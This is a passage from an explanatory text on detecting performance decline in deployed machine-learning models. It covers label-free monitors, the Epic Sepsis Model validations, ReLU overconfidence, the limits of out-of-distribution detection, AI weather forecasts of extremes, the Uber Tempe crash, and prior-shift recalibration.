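Other methods use the model's behaviour as well as its inputs. Garg and colleagues proposed one called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose the pump model misclassifies 180 of 1,000 held-out pumps. The engineers find the confidence level that exactly 180 of them fall below, say 0.72. These need not be the 180 pumps that the model got wrong. If 300 of next month's 1,000 pumps fall below 0.72, ATC estimates the error rate at 30%.

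This works if the link between confidence and error is the same for the new pumps as for the old ones. Garg and colleagues note that a correct threshold exists in principle for the new data, but the engineers would need labels to find it. If a broken sensor makes the model confidently wrong, fewer pumps will fall below the old threshold, and the estimated accuracy will go up.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, instead check whether slightly different versions of a model agree. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of an image classifier disagreed far more on unusual photos than on ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, gets a similar effect from a single network. The last layer produces a range of plausible logits for each input, and drawing different logits from that range gives different sets of answers.

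1. Take a batch of familiar inputs that played no part in training, and draw many alternative sets of answers.
2. Count how often each set differs from the model's main answers, and keep the highest rate.
3. Repeat this with many batches, to learn how high the rate goes when nothing is wrong.
4. Do the same with each new batch in use, and raise an alarm if its rate is in the top 10% of the familiar ones.

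D3M needs no labels in use and no access to the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on hand. On familiar inputs it should raise a false alarm for about one batch in ten. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other monitors on three collections where models do get worse, so a perfect monitor would raise an alarm every time. These are the shares of alarms with batches of 50 inputs:

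| Monitor | Heart-disease records from other hospitals | New version of an image test set (CIFAR-10.1) | Lymph-node slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift test: classifier (CTST) | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Drift test: MMD-D | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Drift test: H-divergence | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Disagreement: Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Disagreement: D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

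The middle column shows that drift tests can miss a change that makes models perform worse. CIFAR-10.1 was designed to imitate the original images, and the differences are subtle, yet models do worse on the new ones. All three drift tests raised the alarm less often than the 10% false-alarm rate that the researchers had set.

D3M was erratic with small batches. On 20 heart patients, it detected the problem 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across ten runs. Detectron did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, which included batches of 10 and 20. But Detectron needs the training data and has to train more models while the system is in use. Engineers must also choose D3M's temperature setting carefully, because if it is too high, D3M catches every failure only by raising an alarm every time.

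The monitor D3M did best when changes in the data were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on records from each half-year after that. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients of other ages, performance dropped clearly, and D3M and all the other monitors detected the drop.

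D3M's guarantees hold only under assumptions about how the inputs and the true answers have changed. Its alternative answers all come from one network and differ only in the last step. If the rest of the network relies on a cue that has stopped working, the alternatives can agree and all be wrong, so D3M would miss the new bearing just as a drift test would.

### A few true labels

A handful of labels gets around much of this. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with many cheap guesses. A second model, the helper, guesses the true answer for each unlabelled case, and the few labelled cases show how far off the guesses are:

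estimated error = error by the helper's guesses, on unlabelled cases + (true error − error by the helper's guesses), on labelled cases

Suppose the helper's guesses imply that the pump model is wrong on 20% of 1,000 unlabelled pumps. On 50 labelled pumps, the model is actually wrong on 15 (30%), but the helper's guesses imply 11 (22%). The guesses understate the error rate by eight points, so adding those to the 20% gives a corrected estimate of 28%. A poor helper makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the method, PPRM, needs no assumption about the helper's quality.

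PPRM tracks the average error since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on that average exceeds the upper bound on the original error, plus a margin that the user chooses. The user also chooses the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm, which Zhang and colleagues set at 25% in most of their experiments.

In one experiment, PPRM monitored an image classifier while noise was slowly added to the pictures. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures. The classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at around step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled pictures did so at around step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test. In a second experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder from step 200. Its error passed the limit at step 280.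 PPRM raised the alarm at around step 500, and the labels-only monitor did so at around step 530.

So most of the benefit comes from having labels at all. The helper's guesses save some additional time, and a better helper saves more. In the language test, alarms took about 450 steps on average with GPT-4.1 as the helper, compared with 509 with a small open model.

Part of the delay comes from averaging the error over the whole period since launch. If a model works well for 600 steps and its error then jumps by ten points, the average takes another 600 steps to rise by five points. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to detect lasting decline, and other methods exist for sudden faults.

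PPRM makes no assumption about the kind of shift, which is an advantage over the label-free methods. But it assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the current ones, and that correct labels arrive at every step. The streaming service's labels arrive 37 days late, so PPRM would measure how the model performed 37 days earlier. For the overhauled pumps, it would track outcomes that the overhaul had changed.

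### Replaying faults on old cases

When engineers have no fresh labels, they can try to recreate current conditions on old cases whose outcomes they know. Leest and colleagues propose a method for this that treats changes in the data pipeline separately from changes in the population.

Many companies' software already logs whether each match between tables succeeded and how old each stored value is. If these logs show that 60% of subscribers' ages are now missing, the engineers delete age from 60% of the old cases and fill the gaps as the live system does. To account for a change in the mix of subscribers, they give more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, comparing them only on inputs the fault hasn't affected. They then run the model on the altered cases and score it against the known outcomes. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they run the model again without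 simulating that fault.

This generally gave better estimates than the other methods. For the streaming data with missing values, the estimated accuracy was off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across twelve benchmark datasets, the errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

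The researchers added these faults to the data themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a list of the ones present. When they combined four faults and left some of them off the list, the estimates got worse with each one they left off. The method also assumes that old and new cases with the same unaffected inputs behave alike in every other respect.

The performance estimate seems to have failed in week 8 of the twelve-week case. The share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance dropped sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. None of the planted faults caused it, and Leest and colleagues did not establish what did. With a delay of 37 days, the first labels for week 8 would have arrived during week 13.

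### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a model being widely used before anyone outside its developer had checked it comes from American hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Its formula was fairly simple (penalised logistic regression), but Epic kept it proprietary.

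Three years later, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside check of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic's own documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team measured 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those who had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across the published outside checks.

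*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. Epic had scored the model against outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria, and the model may not have suited hospitals other than those whose data it was built on. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe these once they suspect an infection, so a high score could reflect what the doctor already suspected.

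*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases in the spring of 2020. The daily number rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. That increase would trigger any monitor of the model's outputs, but it doesn't show whether the model was failing. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients, and severe COVID-19 can itself meet the definition of sepsis, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

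Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it to its own past patients. This time, later testing supported the company's figures. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

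| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row matters most to a hospital considering copying another hospital's settings. An alert threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan, where the threshold has to be 14 to reach the same share. The third row shows that most alerts are still false. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, staff would have to assess between 24 and 69 alerts to find one such patient. The last row counts patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends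 ignoring scores from that period because they vary so much, so the study did not measure how well the model detects some of the fastest cases.

The labels in this study also depend partly on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues recorded sepsis when a patient had signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which they defined as having a culture taken and receiving antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to take those steps can therefore help create the label that makes the alert correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, however, the alert counts as false. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same when the four systems switched to the second version, so the switch probably did not alter the labels much. But the first version had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rate was not free of the model's influence.

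According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients.

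## What does a model do with an event unlike its training data?

Some events have no counterpart in the training data. A sensor reports a vibration beyond any on record, a new virus fills a hospital (as in the spring of 2020, when the sepsis alerts multiplied), or a storm grows stronger than any in the archive. For a common class of networks, it has been proved that confidence approaches 100% on inputs far enough from the training data, whereas a cautious model would divide its probabilities evenly among the possible answers.

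### Confidence far from the data

Suppose a tiny version of the pump model reads only the vibration v, in mm per second, and has a single ReLU unit. Its logit for "failure" exceeds its logit for "no failure" by

gap = 0.4 × max(0, v − 5) − 2

With only two possible answers, the softmax formula reduces to

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The training records stop at 15 mm per second, but the formula doesn't.

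| Vibration (mm per second) | Gap | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 15 (highest in the records) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 22.5 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.99995 |

No record supports the last two rows. A reading of 35 could come from a pump that is shaking apart or from a loose sensor on a healthy pump. Yet the model is more confident there than anywhere in its training data, because it extends the straight line it fitted to the records.

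Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in ReLU networks of any size. Each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits are linear functions of the input. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies in a region with flat sides.

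Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit for class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. The gap between the top class and any other is therefore α times a fixed positive number, plus a constant. It grows in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1.

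The theorem covers networks whose layers are fully connected, convolutional or residual, and whose only nonlinearity is ReLU or a close variant. It does not cover transformers, whose layers are not piecewise linear. It also requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. The pump model fails this condition at low readings, where its only unit is off and the probability of failure stays at 0.12 however far the reading falls. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, with exceptions where two classes tie. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded.

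The effect still occurs with images. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their brightness until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a model trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the brightened images exceeded the permitted brightness range. After the researchers brought them back within it, both models were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of them.

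Models are less overconfident on unfamiliar images that nobody has manipulated. The CIFAR-10 model had an average confidence of 95% on its own test photographs, 83% on noise and 80% on photographs of house numbers. That drop is not nearly large enough, because none of the model's ten possible answers is right for a house number, and an even split would give each of them 10%.

The cause is the network's design. In a radial basis function network, each training example's influence fades with distance, so the logits go to zero far from all the examples and every class gets the same probability. Hein and colleagues proved this too, but such networks are not commonly used. They also tried a different way of training ReLU networks. Half of each batch was noise, altered to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, and the network was trained to give every class the same probability on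 it. The CIFAR-10 model's confidence then fell to 10% on ordinary noise and 26% on house numbers, and it made no more errors on CIFAR-10 photographs than before. Its confidence was still 76% on photographs of other everyday objects, which look much more like the training data.

Even this training did not remove the effect, since multiplying the noise by about 45 again produced 99.9% confidence. Dividing every logit by a constant, a common form of recalibration, does not remove it either. Dividing by two halves the gap between the logits, but the model still reaches the same confidence once the vibration has risen about twice as far.

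### How detectors work and why they miss things

If the model's own output is no warning, a separate detector could check each input and pass the strange ones to a person. Most detectors compute one of these quantities and compare it with a threshold:

- The top softmax probability. The detector treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.
- The energy, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, usually with a minus sign in front. Logits of 2.2 and 0 give a logarithm of 2.3, and logits of 5.2 and 3 give 5.3, although the softmax probabilities are identical. Energy therefore keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, and the detector treats small totals as unfamiliar.
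- The distance in feature space. The detector takes the numbers in the layer just before the logits and measures how far they lie from the average for each class, allowing for the usual spread.
- The density. A separate model learns from the inputs alone how likely each kind of input is, and the detector rejects the unlikely ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these quantities measures whether an input comes from somewhere new. They trained a classifier only to tell apart photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on feature distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A better threshold wouldn't help, because the features lack the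 information needed to tell dogs from cats.

A classifier's confidence reflects doubt about which label fits, assuming that one of them does. A familiar kind of photograph can therefore get low confidence because it contains several objects, and Li and colleagues found that detectors could hardly separate such photographs from unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of about 0.6). Unfamiliar images can also get high confidence. In their tests of 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors that use the logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar, on average. With a language model that classifies pairs of sentences with 96% accuracy, these detectors accepted more than 92% of the pairs from a different task.

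Density models can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones, even though they seem better suited to the job because they estimate likelihood directly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one on the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how many bits it needed per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. It needed 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and only 2.39 for images of house numbers, which it had never encountered. Each image consists of 3,072 pixel values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, and the model rated a typical house-number image as about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely, and two other types of density model showed the same effect. However,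 a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

A strange input can have a high density. Suppose each pump has 100 independent sensors whose readings follow a bell curve. The set of readings with the highest density is the one in which every sensor shows exactly its average. No real pump produces those readings, because some of its sensors are always well above or below average. If a broken logger filled in the average for every sensor, a perfect density model would give the result a higher density than the readings from any real pump. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for some of their models, based on where the two collections are centred and how widely they spread.

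By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x | familiar)

A density model estimates only how likely an input is among familiar data, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Calculating the numerator would require knowing what unfamiliar inputs look like. Li and colleagues show that a better model of the familiar data can even be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

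### Can any detector work?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether a method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They count detection as learnable if, as the examples accumulate, the method's error approaches the lowest achievable for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They proved that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and sometimes even when they can't. It becomes possible under extra conditions, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

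A finite set of records fits too many possibilities to show whether an event missing from it is normal. Suppose the utility's records contain vibration readings of 4.1 and 4.3. A reading of 4.2 may be normal, or it may come from a foreign make of pump that never produces 4.1 or 4.3. A model can't tell which from the records without some assumption about the gaps between recorded values.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the earlier work, but it also identified more cases in which detection is possible. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the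 number of training examples grows. But this can require a very large number of examples, since five readings with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, and an image has thousands of pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the familiar and unfamiliar data in them happen to be well separated.

### What helps in practice

Simple rules can catch the easy cases without machine learning. A rule that flags any vibration above 15 would have caught the reading of 35, however confident the model was. Such a rule misses unusual combinations of ordinary readings, and it makes little sense for pixel values.

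For harder cases, Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether the system should flag a strange input or cope with it. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, mostly wants correct diagnoses from the scanner's images. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated pictures, it got better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

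Another approach adds "something else" to the list of possible answers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. The method therefore suits an operator who knows roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

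Broad training helps because a network that has learned to tell thousands of things apart has more features that can set a new one apart, but it does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues used a very large model trained on images from across the internet to train a classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult test, the classifier still ranked more than 5% of the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

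Disagreement between several versions of a model is also a limited warning sign of unfamiliar inputs. The versions differ because more than one model can fit the training data. As familiar data accumulate, the versions converge and can come to agree about unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues observed this in a small experiment, where a method that averages over many plausible versions became worse at detecting such inputs as the training set grew.

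### Storms that the model has never seen

Weather forecasting is a larger test than any of these. The outcome of every forecast is known within days, and machine-learning forecasts can be compared with those of physics-based models, which calculate the motion of the air from equations and don't need past examples of similar storms.

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The standard version is ERA5. The network takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs the state 6 to 24 hours later (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). It makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next input. These models now beat the best physics-based ones on most standard measures.

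In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of the AI weather model FourCastNet, one of them on data from which they had removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) The copies forecast global weather about equally well overall, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones.

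Other copies of the model trained on data that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. These copies could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

The same thing may explain a success in April 2024, when Dubai had far more rain than the training data contained for that region. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that the AI model GraphCast had forecast the event eight days ahead. They attribute the forecast to comparable storms elsewhere in the model's global training data, and found no sign that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai.

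Models do not always predict unfamiliar events well. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), by Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, examined heat, cold and wind more extreme than anything in the training data for that location. The leading European physics-based model had smaller errors than GraphCast and two other AI models. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

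Such forecasts are mild partly because many of these models learn by minimising the average squared error. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 or 60 metres per second to a town, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40, which is wrong either way and misses the dangerous case. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) suspect that this smoothing also affects a storm's forecast path, by blurring its inner structure and the weather systems around it. They sorted 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024 by track shape, then compared the position errors of the AI model Pangu-Weather with those of the European physics-based model.

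| Track | Storms | Pangu-Weather's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Looping | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Xu and colleagues attribute the AI model's poor result on sudden turns partly to a shortage of examples. But their sample had even fewer looping storms, and the model had its largest advantage on those. Rarity alone can't explain the pattern, and some of it may be chance, because the two groups had only 14 and 7 storms.

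### The 2026 evaluation of 178 cyclones

Most of these studies tested models that produce a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures whose spread expresses the uncertainty. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these newer models with the European physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. It scored each ensemble by how densely its predicted positions clustered around the storm's actual position.

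For storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast did better than the physics-based ensemble on 68% of those that could be scored, and FourCastNet 3 on 58%. The lead was larger in 2025, when an updated GenCast did better on 78% of storms and a model called FGN on about 90%. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. The 2025 figures cover 41 of 53 storms because the researchers left out those that too few ensemble members had reproduced. Leaving them out probably didn't favor the AI models, which reproduced the observed storm in about 78% of their members, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble.

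Cyclone intensity remains a weakness. In forecasts up to several days ahead, both FGN and GenCast made the peak winds too weak, and the spread of their ensembles was still miscalibrated. The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast storms that are too weak. The makers of both models had trained them further on sharper data, but the forecast storms still resembled those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the error.

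These results are consistent with the missing-cyclone experiment. Chalumeau and colleagues included any storm whose winds reached 64 knots (about 119 km/h), and four decades of training data contain many such storms, so cyclones are familiar to the model even though they are rare at any one place. The evaluation covered only known storms, so it doesn't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

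How the models would behave outside their training data depends on whether they have learned something like the physics, and the evidence is mixed. In real cyclones, lower central pressure goes with stronger winds. FGN's forecasts showed a rank correlation of −0.83 between the two, close to the −0.88 in the reference data, even though pressure and wind were scored separately in training.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, which ought to be practically impossible because processes such as friction erase information about the past. A physics-based simulation run in reverse blows up almost at once, but a network's reconstruction of the past stayed skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Unlike physics-based models, AI models also lack the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance grows very quickly at small scales and then spreads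 to larger ones. An AI ensemble that starts from tiny differences therefore spreads too slowly and looks more certain than it should. With larger starting differences, AI and physics-based ensembles spread at similar rates.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace all this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The omission seems to help accuracy. Versions of Pangu-Weather that predict 24 hours at a time stay skilful for 9.3 days but show no butterfly effect, while a version that predicts one hour at a time behaves more like the real atmosphere and loses its skill after two days. A model can therefore forecast ordinary weather very well without following the physics, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how it will handle a storm outside the historical record.

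One possible remedy is to simulate the extreme storms that the training data lacks. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use a weather model that lets them calculate how each detail of the starting conditions affects the outcome. They adjust those details slightly until an ordinary storm becomes an extreme one. Their adjustments turned a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They obtained similar results with four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. The simulated storms can only be as realistic as the weather model that produced them.

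### A pedestrian in Tempe

A forecaster has days to question an odd forecast, but an automated car's mistake has to be caught within seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

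Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, changing the label several times. Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system also discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it could have used to work out that she was moving into the car's path. Without that record, she could appear to be stationary.

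The system detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, because false alarms had been causing unnecessary hard braking. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

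A better-calibrated classifier might not have saved Herzberg, since the loss of her track and the one-second delay resulted from the engineers' decisions. But the rapid changes of label were a sign that the system could not identify the object, and it had no rule for slowing down in response.

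## How does an unrepresentative sample skew a model's confidence?

Training data can omit a kind of event, as in the experiment without strong cyclones. More often, the data include the event but in the wrong proportion, because someone collected cases where it was easiest. The model's confidence can then be accurate for the sample but not for the cases the model is used on.

### From a balanced sample to a rare disease

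Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients with a disease and 1,000 without it. One combination of test results occurs in 80 of the sick patients and 20 of the healthy ones, so the model gives it a score of 0.80, which is correct for this sample. The hospital then uses the model to screen 10,000 people, of whom 2% have the disease. If the combination is as common in each group as before, it occurs in 8% of the 200 sick people (16) and 2% of the 9,800 healthy ones (196). The true chance of disease for people with this combination is then 16/212, or about 0.075.

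This is a prior shift, because only the frequency of the disease has changed. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. For an input x,

P(sick | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | sick) / P(x | healthy)] × [P(sick) / P(healthy)]

The left side is the odds of disease given x. In a prior shift, the first factor on the right stays the same and only the second changes. Dividing the equation for deployment by the equation for training therefore leaves

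correct odds = model's odds × (deployment odds / training odds)

In the example, the model's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, the deployment odds are 2/98 and the training odds are 1. The correct odds are about 0.082, which is a probability of 0.075. The formula gives these results for other scores:

| Model's score | True chance where 2% are sick |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 |
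| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on its training source, needs this correction under label shift, which is another name for prior shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that when there are more than two possible answers, engineers multiply each probability by the ratio of the answer's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one.

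A hospital that doesn't know the new frequency can sometimes work it out without outcome labels. Suppose the model flags 70% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If a fraction q of the people screened are sick, the model will flag a fraction 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) of everyone screened. If it flags 11.2%, q is 2%.

### When the correction fails

That estimate is sensitive to small errors in its inputs. If the model flagged 12.4% of people instead, q would be 4%, and the true chance behind a score of 0.80 would be 0.14 rather than 0.075. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would have the same effect.

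The formula also fails if the sick people found by screening differ from those in the training data. The training patients may have come to the hospital because they felt ill, while screening finds milder cases. If the combination of test results occurs in only 4% of these milder cases, it will turn up in 8 sick people and 196 healthy ones, and the true chance of being sick will be 0.04. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check. A pure prior shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so if the AUROC changes in use, the shift is not purely a prior shift. An unchanged AUROC doesn't confirm a pure prior shift, and measuring the AUROC requires outcome labels.

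Finally, the correction starts from the model's own odds, so it carries over any error in them. If only 70% of the training population with a score of 0.80 were sick, the corrected figure should be 0.045. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) describes an image classifier whose probabilities were miscalibrated even without a shift, so the correction had to rescale the log-probabilities as well as move them up or down.

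### Why engineers balance their data

Engineers often create a prior shift on purpose. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that answers "healthy" every time is 99% accurate. A calibrated model may be little better at the usual threshold of 0.5, because few patients or none have a risk that high. Many engineers therefore change the training data until half the cases are positive. The three common methods are:

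- Random undersampling, which discards negative cases.
- Random oversampling, which repeats positive cases.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which invents positive cases. It takes a real one, picks one of its nearest positive neighbours (usually from the closest five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them.

More than 34,000 works cite the original 2002 SMOTE paper, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026).

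Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured how balancing changes a model's scores. They simulated 24 situations with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 input variables, and an event frequency of 30%, 10% or 1%. For each situation, they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted logistic regression models with and without balancing, and tested them on 100,000 new cases with the natural event frequency. They also used the records of 3,369 women to build models that predict which ovarian tumours are malignant.

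Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every score's log-odds to correct the general level of the predictions. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the scores are too high. Balancing makes the training odds 1, so the prior-shift formula predicts an intercept equal to the logarithm of the event's real odds. The table compares that prediction with the measured values. Its last two rows come from *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients.

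| Data | Event frequency | Predicted intercept | Measured after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, under- or oversampling | 4% | −3.2 | −3.4 and −3.3 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE | 4% | −3.2 | −1.8 |

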